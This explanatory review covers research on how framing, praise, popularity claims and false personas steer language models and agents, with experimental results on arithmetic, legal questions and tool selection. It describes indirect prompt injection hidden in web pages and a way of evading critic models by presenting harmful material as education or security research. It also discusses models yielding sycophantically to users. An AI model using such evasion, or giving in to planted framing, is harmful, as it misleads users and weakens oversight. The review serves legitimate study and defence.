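# How framing, sentiment and false personas steer language models, and why input filters miss it

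## What is semantic manipulation, and how is its effect measured?

Semantic manipulation means shaping text so that a language model reaches the conclusion the writer wants, without giving the model a command. The term comes from *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 working paper on SSRN by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper deals with text that AI agents encounter on the web, but the same technique can influence any model that takes in outside text, such as a chatbot that summarises a report.

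For example, a small company might ask an AI agent to compare two accounting programs and recommend one. The agent searches the web and opens a vendor's page, which lists features, a price, and the vendor's claim that its program is "the industry-standard solution". Nothing on the page addresses the agent or asks it to do anything. The agent recommends that program. The phrase may have tipped the recommendation, or the agent may have chosen the program for its price and features. Franklin and colleagues use the same phrase as an example of superlative language that sounds objective, but they report no test of it.

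The phrase can matter because of how a language model produces an answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text before it. That text, called the context, includes the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the model, the documents the model has received, and the answer so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses that the model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. A word of praise therefore enters the same calculation as the price. Franklin and colleagues suggest that a page full of such words skews the statistical make-up of the context, which makes a summary of the page more likely to have the same slant.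 Most systems also pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same context can produce different answers.

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to browse or buy on a user's behalf. Much of its context comes from retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and adds them to the model's input. The user often never sees these documents. Someone who reads an advertisement can discount it, but the company in the example sees only a recommendation.

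Developers put two kinds of check around such systems. An input filter is a classifier that scores incoming text and either blocks it or passes it to the main model. A critic model is a second model that checks a text, an answer or a planned action for safety.

### The three forms

Franklin and colleagues sort the hazards that agents meet online into six classes, according to which part of an agent's operation each one targets, such as perception, memory or action. Semantic manipulation, which has three forms, is the class that targets reasoning. They describe it as influencing the information an agent puts together, without overt commands, so that the agent reaches a conclusion in line with an attacker's goals.

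Biased phrasing and framing is the form of manipulation used in the accounting example. The author fills a source text with emotional or authoritative language and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. Franklin and colleagues put a mixed set of influences under this heading, including the name of a text's supposed author, an upsetting story before an unrelated task, and an arbitrary first number that pulls later estimates towards it. These may well work through different mechanisms, but in each case the task stays the same while its context changes.

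In what the paper calls oversight and critic evasion, an attacker writes a text so that it looks acceptable to a checking model. For example, the attacker might describe harmful material as education or security research, which the critic's guidelines allow. This doesn't quite fit the paper's definition of semantic manipulation, which excludes overt commands, because the material described this way is often an instruction. The most sensible reading is that the description is the semantic manipulation, since it changes the critic's verdict, and the instruction is a separate attack on the main model. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

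Persona hyperstition is a loop in which descriptions of a model shape how the model answers. A persona is the character a model presents through its name, manner and apparent values. "Hyperstition" is a term from cultural theory for a fiction that gains real force as people repeat it. People describe a model online in a certain way, and the descriptions reach the model through web search, retrieval, or the training data of a later version. The model then gives answers that fit the description, and people quote those answers, which adds more descriptions. In the paper's made-up example, internet users nickname a bot RoboStalin for its writing style, and the bot later gives "Stalin" as its surname. Such a loop can start without anybody intending it, so persona hyperstition counts as semantic manipulation only when someone seeds the story on purpose.

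### How it differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection, the better-known danger, is an instruction placed in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instruction into the chat, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides it in a web page, document or email that the model will process. On the accounting vendor's page, an indirect injection would be a line, perhaps invisible to human visitors, with an instruction for any model to recommend the program.

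An order of that kind has no ordinary reason to appear on a product page, so an inspector who finds it can identify it as an attack. If it works, the agent may also do something visibly outside its task, such as sending a file to a stranger. An agent influenced by the phrase "the industry-standard solution" still does what the user asked. It compares two programs and recommends one, and an unbiased comparison might have led to the same recommendation. Franklin and colleagues say this is why semantic manipulation can get past filters that look for overt attacks.

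The boundary between injection and semantic manipulation is less clear than their definitions suggest. "Choose the program that accountants trust" is grammatically a command, but also an ordinary slogan for human customers. If the NCSC is right that a model has no built-in line between data and instructions, the slogan and a hidden order both reach the model as text that makes some continuations more probable than others. The distinction is useful for describing what an author wrote, but it would be a mistake to assume that the model processes the two separately.

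### The framing effect in people

Psychologists studied this sort of influence in people long before anyone applied it to machines. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by presenting the same facts differently. The standard demonstration is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it.

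One group of 152 people read about the programs in terms of lives saved. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option, and 28% chose B, the gamble.

Another 155 people read about the programs in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would die. Only 22% of this group chose Program C, the certain option, and 78% chose Program D, the gamble.

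Programs A and C are the same, since 400 deaths among 600 people leave 200 alive. Programs B and D are the same gamble, which also saves 200 people on average (one third of 600). Changing the wording from "saved" to "die" lowered the share of people who chose the certain option by 50 percentage points. (A percentage point, or point, is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 60% is 10 points.) Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose.

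*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes the effect as reliable and reported in hundreds of papers, but its size varies. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset*, which gives results from 42 countries, 66.2% of participants chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 36.5% chose it when they were described as deaths. That gap is about 30 points, compared with 50 in the original study. The size of a framing effect depends on the wording and the people tested, and there is no reason to expect models to be more uniform.

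Franklin and colleagues extend the idea to language models and say that the models' answers shift with framing in predictable ways. The comparison is safest when limited to behaviour, because a model's answers can move in the same direction as a student's without anything in the model that corresponds to a dread of losses. The disease problem is also so famous that the training text of most large models probably includes it and its published results. A model that reproduces the 1981 pattern on the original wording may be reflecting little more than that exposure.

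### Measuring the influence

The framing effect in the 1981 study appears only in the comparison between the groups. Each student saw one version and gave one answer, and any of them might have answered the same way after seeing the other version. Experiments on models also compare answers across versions, but a researcher can run the same model on both, as often as the budget allows, starting from a fresh context each time.

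The element that differs between the versions is the cue: a word of praise, an author's name, an emotional opening. The size of its influence on an answer is the probability of that answer with the cue minus its probability without it:

effect = P(answer | cue) − P(answer | no cue)

Researchers estimate the two probabilities with a paired test, running the same task many times with and without the cue and comparing the answers. In the accounting example, with invented numbers, the agent recommends the program in 50 of 100 runs without the phrase "the industry-standard solution", and in 70 of 100 runs when the phrase is added and nothing else changes. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

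Now suppose the company's manager sees only one answer, and it recommends the program. If the phrase never pushes the agent away from the program, about 50 of the 70 recommendations would have been made without it, and about 20 would not. The manager can't tell which kind this one is, even from the agent's stated reasons, because the agent can cite the price and the features in all 70 cases. An auditor couldn't reliably infer from the answer whether the page contained the phrase, either. If the auditor starts out thinking the phrase is equally likely to be present or absent, one recommendation raises the probability that it was present from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. One answer also gives no information about the size of the effect, because measuring that requires comparing answers with and without the phrase.

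Even 200 runs leave considerable uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.7 × 0.3)/100 + (0.5 × 0.5)/100, or about 0.068, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 33 points. With ten runs of each version and results of seven and five, the same approximation gives an interval from about −22 to +62 points. That test could not rule out that the phrase has no effect or the opposite effect.

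Many experimenters set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of tokens, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so a hundred runs of the same task provide little more information than one. To get more information, experimenters can vary the task instead. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether sales language in a tool's description changes which tool an agent picks, using temperature zero and 20 variants of the material in each subject area. The probabilities in such a study are shares of tasks, and the result shows how often the cue changes the choice across tasks of that type.

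Changing nothing else is also difficult. Adding a phrase makes a page longer, and the model might favour longer pages. Wang therefore built each description from a functional core that both tools shared, an optional phrase of praise, and neutral filler to even out the length. Wang also showed each pair of tools in both orders. This proved necessary, since position in the list affected the models' choices even more than praise did.

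A change in percentage points should be reported with its starting level. A rise from 5% to 25% and a rise from 50% to 70% are both 20 points, but the first is a fivefold increase. A product that an agent already recommends 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however strong the cue. The change is also a net figure, so 20 points can mean that the cue switched 30 runs in 100 toward the product and 10 away from it. Some experiments, including an exploratory part of Wang's, instead report "points above 50". In these, the agent chooses between a sales-heavy description and a neutral one, and the score is the percentage of trials in which it chose the sales-heavy one, minus 50. A score of +30 means that it did so in 80% of trials. These experiments have no condition without the cue, so their scores should not be put on the same scale as the differences described above.

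### Cues that carry information

An effect of 20 points shows that the phrase influenced the agent. It doesn't show whether the phrase misled the agent, because some cues are evidence, and a sensible reader should respond to evidence.

Probability theory gives a way to tell the cases apart. A reader should multiply the odds that a product is good by the following ratio:

P(author writes the phrase | product is good) / P(author writes the phrase | product is poor)

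An independent reviewer might call 60% of good programs "industry standard" but only 20% of poor ones. The phrase is then three times as likely to describe a good program as a poor one, and this ratio of 3 should move a reader who began at even odds to three to one, or from a probability of 50% to 75%. That 25-point shift is larger than the one in the worked example, but it is justified. A vendor describing its own program is likely to use the phrase whether the program is good or poor. The ratio is then close to 1, so the phrase carries little information and should hardly change the reader's estimate.

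Some research on people suggests that even a plain framing effect can be more reasonable than it looks. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each follows from the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Their encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, gives the example of a research team with a fixed record of successes and failures. Speakers are more likely to mention the success rate if the team generally impresses them and the failure rate if it does not, so a listener who thinks better of the team after hearing about its successes is responding to a real regularity. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar account of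 why people rate ground beef more highly when it is called "75% lean" than when it is called "25% fat". On that account, the word "lean" implies that beef is usually less lean than this, and listeners use that information when they rate the beef.

Sher and McKenzie make this defence for descriptions of a single attribute, like the beef and the research team, and leave open whether it extends to risky choices such as the disease problem. The defence also depends on speakers choosing their words in the usual way. If a vendor writes "industry-standard" because the words sell, the wording is no longer a reliable guide to the facts, and the inference that normally helps a listener helps the vendor instead. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well have picked up the same inference and its weakness.

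To show that a cue causes errors, and doesn't merely influence choices, an experimenter has to account for any useful information the cue carries. One method is to remove that information. Wang defined praise as the part of sales language that makes no checkable claim, and used a script to confirm that no phrase of praise contained numbers, units or words about what a tool can do. Some information can still remain. A claim that a tool is popular among developers would be evidence if it were true, although the agent in the experiment could not check it. A stricter method is to attach the praise to an option that is plainly worse for the task, such as a tool that lacks a capability the user needs. If the praise still makes the agent more likely to choose that tool, the agent has made a mistake, regardless of how much evidence a word like "popular" provides.

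### Marketing and attack

The definition of semantic manipulation depends on the author's intent, which is seldom visible in the text. Franklin and colleagues list commercial actors who seek covert endorsements for their products alongside criminals after private data and states that spread disinformation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) instead places advertisers and platform operators among the non-adversarial parties that shape what agents do, separate from attackers who use prompt injection. It acknowledges that current frameworks do not reliably separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation. In one of its examples, an agent prompts a person to stand up. The same prompt may serve the person's health, or it may chiefly serve an insurer that wants policyholders to comply with its rules.

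Product pages have the same ambiguity. Wang remarks that listings in tool directories double as advertising, since each provider writes its own entry and earns traffic when an agent picks its tool. One vendor may have put "the industry-standard solution" on its page years ago for human customers. Another may add the phrase this year after finding that agents respond to it. If the two pages are otherwise alike, a paired test will measure the same effect for both, and a filter that scores only the text will give them the same score.

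## Does a model answer differently when the same facts are worded differently?

Models often answer differently when the same facts are reworded, and the size of the difference varies widely between models and tasks. Results are easiest to interpret when the question has a correct answer, because a model that gets a sum right under one wording and wrong under another has made a mistake.

### Arithmetic with a leading word

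Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, built 300 problems that compare two people on something countable, such as hours or money. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write the problems from an example, and two reviewers checked the equations. In the example, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Mondays, half as long on Wednesdays and twice as long on Saturdays. Person B also cleans for 8 hours on Mondays, but twice as long on Wednesdays and half as long on Saturdays. Both clean for 28 hours in total (8 + 4 + 16 for Person A and 8 + 16 + 4 for Person B). A model asked how Person B's total compares with Person A's should choose "equal" from the options "less", "more" and "equal".

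Each problem came with seven kinds of wording. One was neutral, three put "more", "less" or "equal" into a direct question, such as whether Person A spent more, and three put the word into a passing remark, such as that Person A often spends more. The added wording went either before or after the problem, which made 14 versions of each problem. In May 2025 the researchers ran them all on six models at temperature zero: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and two small Qwen2.5 models.

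Each answer has its own error rate. "More" is the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 problems, so a model that answers "more" to 148 of those 213 has a 69.5% error rate for "more". The table gives the rates for two of the models when they had to answer in one word and the added wording came last.

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini, wrong "more" | GPT-4o-mini, wrong "less" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrong "more" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrong "less" |
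|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.5% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 12.2% |
| Remark with "more" | 95.8% | 3.9% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Remark with "less" | 0.5% | 98.3% | 58.2% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers followed the word in the remark almost completely. By contrast, a remark with "more" made Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answer "less" more often. This may be because the example remark describes Person A, while the answer concerns Person B. If Person A often spends more, then Person B presumably spends less. Sonnet's errors fit this inference rather than the word itself. If so, the remark is more than a change of wording, because it also gives the model misleading evidence.

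The direct questions have a related problem. A model asked whether Person A spent more may answer from Person A's perspective, but the scoring uses Person B's perspective. Shafiei and colleagues noticed something similar when they asked for reasoning in a fixed format. Models often calculated the right totals and then described the result from the other person's perspective, using the word in the prompt.

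The word "equal" avoids the confusion because it means the same from either side. When a remark with "equal" came before the problem, Sonnet wrongly answered "equal" in 94.7% of the cases where that error was possible, compared with 42.7% under neutral wording. A direct question with "equal" raised the rate to only 57.3% when it came first and left it slightly below the neutral rate when it came last. GPT-4o-mini almost never answered "equal" wrongly under any wording.

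These models also did little better than guessing. The error rates in the table, together with those for "equal", imply that under neutral wording GPT-4o-mini solved about 34% of the problems and Sonnet about 37%, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three answers. The models had to answer in one word, so they couldn't write out the sum. When Shafiei and colleagues let them reason step by step in free text, most of the error rates fell below 30% and the added words had much less influence. The large effects of wording were therefore measured on models that hadn't worked out the answer.

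The researchers also replaced "Person B" with descriptions such as "a woman" or "a man". With a direct "more" question before the problem, Sonnet's wrong "more" answers rose from 20.2% to 46.0% for a woman and 44.6% for a man. The rise was nearly the same for both, so gender can't explain much of it.

### Questions that assume an answer

A question can also contain the answer its author expects. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing QA* by expanding 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated household robotics into 54,756 questions. Specialists in each field decided the correct answers. In one legal case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong options.

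Each question favours either the correct option or a wrong one. The assumption may be in the question itself ("Is this a consumer question?"), in a reason attached to the question, or in both. The yes-or-no questions also come in plain and negated forms. "This is not a consumer question, correct?" mentions the same option as the plain version but reverses the right answer.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models with openly available weights on the law, finance and medicine questions. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and had 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On yes-or-no questions, the models' average accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 61.0%, but no model answered every question correctly for any case. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was similar, from 48.0% to 60.3%, but the models answered every question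 correctly in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

A hypothetical model that categorises every case correctly, but agrees with any statement ending in "correct?", could have a fair average score and zero consistency.

| Question about the small claim | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | No |
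| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes |

The model gets three of the four right. Over 100 such cases, it answers 300 of 400 questions correctly, an accuracy of 75%, but never gets a whole case right. Another model might answer all four questions correctly in 75 cases and all four incorrectly in the other 25. Its accuracy is also 75%, but it is fully consistent in the 75 cases it gets right. A benchmark that asks each question in only one wording cannot distinguish between these two models.

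The zero in the real results is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The yes-or-no averages are not far above the 50% that a model would get by always answering "yes". The whole-case test is also strict, because a case has about 63 yes-or-no questions on average. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all 63 right only about 4% of the time (0.95^63). Some of the official answers are debatable. One question asks whether the small claim is a courts question based on the person's dissatisfaction with the closed shop. The expected answer is "no", although the case is a courts question, so a model could fail by sticking to the correct category.

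The multiple-choice results are better evidence, because a multiple-choice question can be neutral. The models scored 55–62% on neutral questions, 70–90% on questions that favoured the correct option, and 48–62% on questions that favoured a wrong one. Seven of the nine models scored higher than on neutral questions when the wording favoured the correct option and lower when it favoured a wrong one. The other two, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored 1 or 2 points higher than on neutral questions even when the wording favoured a wrong option.

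Larger models were less affected by the wording. When the assumption appeared only in the question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4% if the question named the correct option and 34.3% if it named a wrong one. The 70B version scored 67.3% and 61.0%. The gap shrank from 50 points to 6, partly because the larger model gained less from being given the right answer.

The effect was weaker in the robotics tasks, where GPT-4.1 mini planned household chores in a simulator. It completed 56% of the work under neutral instructions, 55% when both the instruction and an attached reason favored the right plan, and 49% when both favored a wrong one.

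### False presuppositions and sycophancy

Kim and colleagues separate the framing effect from sycophancy, a model's tendency to yield to a user's opinion. Suppose the manager who is choosing accounting software asks, "Since this program encrypts its backups, is it suitable for client records?" If the program doesn't encrypt them, a model that answers "yes" may have reasoned sensibly from a false presupposition. If the manager instead writes, "I'm convinced this program is suitable, don't you agree?", the question contains no new claim about the program, so a model that changes its answer to match is yielding to the manager's opinion.

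An experimenter could distinguish the two causes by telling the model that the backups are unencrypted. An error caused by the false presupposition should then disappear, while one caused by deference to the manager might remain. The difference also matters for text on the web, because a vendor's page can contain a false presupposition even though it gives the model no user opinion to defer to.

The results from Kim and colleagues do not distinguish agreeing with the user from reasoning on a false premise as clearly as their definitions do. Some of their questions have the form "This is A, right?", which sounds like a user stating an opinion. In multiple choice, models that saw only a misleading reason scored 67–85%, higher than on neutral questions, which is hard to explain if they were reasoning from a false premise. Accuracy fell mostly when the question named a wrong option. This looks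 at least as much like a habit of agreeing as like reasoning from a bad assumption.

### The admissions experiment and anchoring

In an experiment from *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Echterhoff and colleagues, GPT-4 judged invented college applicants. It admitted 78.0% of them when the prompt was about rejecting and 37.5% when it was about admitting, a difference of 40.5 points. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) cite the experiment in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a model plays an admissions officer and sees one student's profile with a question about either admitting or rejecting the student.

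GPT-4 chose admission more often when the prompt asked about rejecting than when it asked about admitting. If the prompts called for a yes or a no, the likely explanation is that GPT-4 leaned toward "no", which it would have answered to 62.5% of the questions about admitting and 78.0% of those about rejecting. The open models in the FramingQA test mostly leaned toward "yes" and did better when that was the right answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 40.5-point gap in admission rates is no guide to what a current model would do.

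Researchers have used similar set-ups to study anchoring, in which an earlier number or decision pulls a later judgment towards it. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* includes a test of whether seeing Student A's profile and admission decision first changes the model's decision on Student B. In simulated bargaining by Takenami and colleagues (2025), seller agents instructed to anchor obtained higher final prices.

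Neither design holds the facts completely fixed. A rejected first applicant may suggest that the college is selective, and a high opening price is some evidence of what the seller hopes to get. A cleaner test would use a number plainly unrelated to the decision.

### Are newer models steadier?

The best evidence that some models resist framing comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compares reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, with conversational models, which usually reply directly. The researchers gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options, the explanation they asked for, and whether the outcomes appeared as gains or losses. They queried each version ten times and gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States.

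The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely insensitive to all three changes. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were highly sensitive to them, and gain and loss framing affected them considerably more than it affected the people. Ge and colleagues also compared open models that share a base but differ in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. This suggests that training for mathematical reasoning is a main cause of the difference.

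This null result may be narrower than "insensitive to framing" suggests. The researchers count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions, which suits gambles whose winnings turn into losses better than one set of outcomes worded two ways. The gambles also have a best answer that a model can find by multiplying each payoff by its probability, adding up the results, and comparing the totals. If it does this correctly, the presentation should have little effect on its choice.

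The newer models did worse on advice about a medical treatment or an investment, which is harder to reduce to a calculation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each gave the odds either as a chance of success (such as 80%) or as the equivalent chance of not succeeding (20%). Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered that they were uncertain.

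Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the models that Ge and colleagues found to be steady with gambles, but that steadiness evidently did not carry over to advice, where its recommendations changed more often than those of the small GPT-4.1-mini.

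Most of the changes were modest. Only 0.63% of the comparisons switched between "yes" and "no", and nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The difference between "uncertain" and "no" could still matter a good deal to a patient deciding on a treatment.

Giving more information to models that answer directly only partly reduces the effect of wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which six such models could open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The extra details did not remove the effect in most of the models, and two still had gaps of 28 to 66 points between the gain and loss wordings. Where the gap narrowed, the result is hard to interpret, because most of the details counted against the gamble and so pushed the models toward the safe option under both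 wordings.

Larger models show less cognitive bias on average. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports a test of 45 models on judgment problems written by psychologists, in which 17.8% to 57.3% of answers fitted a known cognitive bias. Larger size reduced the bias by up to 39.5%, and more specific prompts reduced it by up to 14.9%. These figures combine several biases, so they do not show how much size reduces framing effects.

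### Framing or ordinary prompt sensitivity?

Framing may be just one of many irrelevant changes to a prompt that affect a language model's answer. *DeFrame* (2026) lists the framing effect among several kinds of prompt sensitivity, alongside errors with negation and distraction by irrelevant context. Running the same prompt again shows how much an answer varies by chance, but not whether a change of frame alters the answer more often than a harmless paraphrase would.

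The direction of the changes is a better test. If a new wording only adds noise, about half of the changed answers should move each way. Of the 2,153 recommendations that changed in the advice experiment, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice less favourable when the prompt mentioned failure. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three models on conversational versions of 32 scenarios. Answers differed substantially more often between the two wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording.

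Some of these changes may be reasonable, since on Sher and McKenzie's account a person who writes "a 20% chance of not succeeding" may be signalling worry. But the changes go in one direction far too often to be random.

The 82 models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) showed an even larger shift. Each model voted alone in a scenario where its own interest conflicted with the group's and the result depended on how many others voted the same way. The second option received 4.3% of the votes under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one, with 1,640 votes in each condition. The 64.5-point gap is too large to be run-to-run variation in samples of that size, though it differed greatly between model families. The experiment compared only two descriptions, so it can't identify which words caused the shift.

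Some changes of wording have no effect, which also helps distinguish framing from general sensitivity to wording. Buecheler and colleagues showed GPT-4o pairs of matched products, one described as the choice of "25% of shoppers" and the other as the choice of "1 in 4 shoppers". They then raised the price of the product with the percentage until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. GPT-4o accepted no price premium for the percentage, and at most 0.2% for a rating of 4.8 out of 5 over 9.6 out of 10, whereas gain and loss wording had a large effect in the same test. The method measures a premium for only one wording in each pair, so a preference for "1 in 4" would also register as zero.

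Framing is useful to someone who wants a particular conclusion if they can predict which way it will push the model, but the direction often depends on the model. The same remark pushed GPT-4o-mini toward "more" and Claude Sonnet 3.7 toward "less", so an author who relied on it would need to know which model would read the text. Gain and loss wording has a more predictable effect. All seven models in the advice experiment rated the action as riskier, on average, when the prompt gave the chance of failure.

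## Do praise and popularity claims change what AI agents choose?

Praise and popularity claims change what many AI agents choose, and can lead an agent to pick a tool that can't do the job. Praise usually moves a model toward the praised option, unlike the framings in the previous section, which often moved different models in different directions. The size of the effect depends on the model, the kind of claim and how else the options differ.

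### Praise in tool listings

Wang studied tool registries, which are public directories where agents find tools such as weather services and email senders. In each trial, an agent received one user request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one of the tools. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang tested nano on 11 kinds of task and, for budget reasons, mini on three.

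Wang tested four kinds of praise for a tool, each alone and all together: superlatives ("world-class"), social proof (popularity among developers), authority claims (endorsements from well-known software architects) and outcome framing (a promise of delighted users). For comparison, some listings instead had a checkable specification, such as a weather forecast's grid resolution of 9 km. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the models picked the tool.

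| Text added to the listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31.2 | +39.2 |
| Social proof | +17.8 | +15.9 |
| Authority | +6.6 | +24.0 |
| Outcome framing | +5.9 | +4.2 |
| All four kinds of praise | +43.7 | +43.1 |
| Checkable specification | +28.0 | +39.6 |

With all four kinds of praise, nano picked the tool 96% of the time instead of 53%, and mini picked it 90% of the time instead of 47%. The increase for nano was 15.7 points larger than with the specification, while the difference for mini was too small to distinguish from zero. A single superlative worked about as well as the specification in both models.

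The comparison is a slightly unfair test of whether the models can tell a fact from a boast. The agent couldn't check either one, and a resolution of 9 km means little when the other listing gives no figure to compare it with.

Wang preregistered these experiments, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but did so in a dated entry in the project's own repository rather than in an independent registry. The results are provisional because two raters have not finished judging whether any of the praise makes a checkable claim. Wang is the sole author, and the paper reports no replication by another group.

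The best check on the results comes from three kinds of task that Wang set aside and ran only once, after settling the analysis. On these tasks, all four kinds of praise together still raised picks by 35.0 points in nano and 31.5 in mini (which ran on two of the three). No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. This is only weak evidence that the single kinds have no effect, because the smaller sample could reliably detect only effects of at least about 16 to 26 points. Still, the ranking in the table is less secure than the combined effect of all four.

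### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

In another set of trials, Wang attached the praise to a tool unsuited to the request. For example, a user wants to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message. The praised tool can send to up to 3 recipients and its rival to up to 500, and both listings state their limits plainly.

The effect of praise depended on why the tool was unfit. Neither model ever picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. When the tool had a numeric limit that was too small, the four kinds of praise together raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%. Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21% on the two tasks it ran.

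The 51% is an average over four very different tasks. Praise raised nano's wrong picks from 0% to 20% for the newsletter, from 5% to 35% for a calendar booking with 40 attendees, and from 8% to 68% for a web search that needed 15 sources when the praised tool returned 5. For a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. The rival's limit was 2 GB, so the agent had to convert units to compare the two. Praise may do the most harm when the model already finds the comparison hard, although Wang notes that there were too few applications to establish the cause.

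These trials are the strongest evidence in the paper that praise causes mistakes, but they have two weaknesses. Wang divided the limits into numbers and categories only after seeing the data. This part of the study also lacked the length-matching filler, so the praised descriptions were longer than their rivals, and some of the effect could come from length. On the held-out tasks, nano's wrong picks still rose from 5% to 31%, but mini made no wrong picks.

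### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models

An earlier exploratory experiment by Wang, which was not preregistered, gave five models a choice between a sales-heavy description and a neutral description of the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 picked the sales-heavy one in about 95% of trials, o4-mini in 92%, GPT-5.4-mini in 82%, GPT-5.4-nano in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. These figures probably overstate the effect of praise, because the sales text was longer and included words that hinted at capability, such as "fastest", and because Wang chose tasks that had shown large effects in earlier runs.

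Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks the most resistant of the five models, though its habit of picking the tool listed second may hide some of the effect of praise. No single kind of praise moved its picks more than 3 points from an even split, whereas a superlative alone led GPT-5.4-mini to pick the praised tool 100% of the time. In trials that paired a sales-heavy listing with a neutral one, Claude picked the second tool 74% of the time, so the wording had less room to affect its choice. In the two tasks where it had no such habit, it picked the sales-heavy tool about 89% of the time.

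Claude's mistakes were different too. When a request called for broad coverage, and the sales-heavy tool returned 5 search results while the neutral one returned 10, Claude picked the sales-heavy tool in 28% of trials. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked it in 75% to 100%. But Claude also picked a tool with the wrong regional coverage in 18% of trials, which the other three never did, so it wasn't more careful in every respect.

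### Why the order of the options has to be balanced

When Wang gave nano and mini two identical tool listings, the models picked the first about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of about 72 percentage points.

An experimenter who ignored this could get almost any result. The table shows how often nano picked a tool in each position, with and without the four kinds of praise.

| Position of the tool | Without praise | With praise | Difference |
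|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 94% | 18 points |
| Second | 29% | 98% | 69 points |

Wang ran every trial in both orders, and the 44-point effect of praise reported for nano is the average of 18 points when the tool came first and 69 when it came second. Praise added less in first position because nano already picked the first tool most of the time. An experimenter who put the tool first when praised and second when not would have measured a 65-point effect, much of it due to position.

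Balancing the order of the options makes the average fair, but the average can still hide a large effect of order. Nano picked the praised but unfit tool 51% of the time overall. Based on the gap between the two orders, the rate was about 86% when that tool came second and about 15% when it came first. An agent that always takes the first option would pick a praised product exactly half the time in a balanced test, so it would look indifferent to the praise. Buecheler and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B from their model comparisons for this reason, since it took the first option about 97% of the time.

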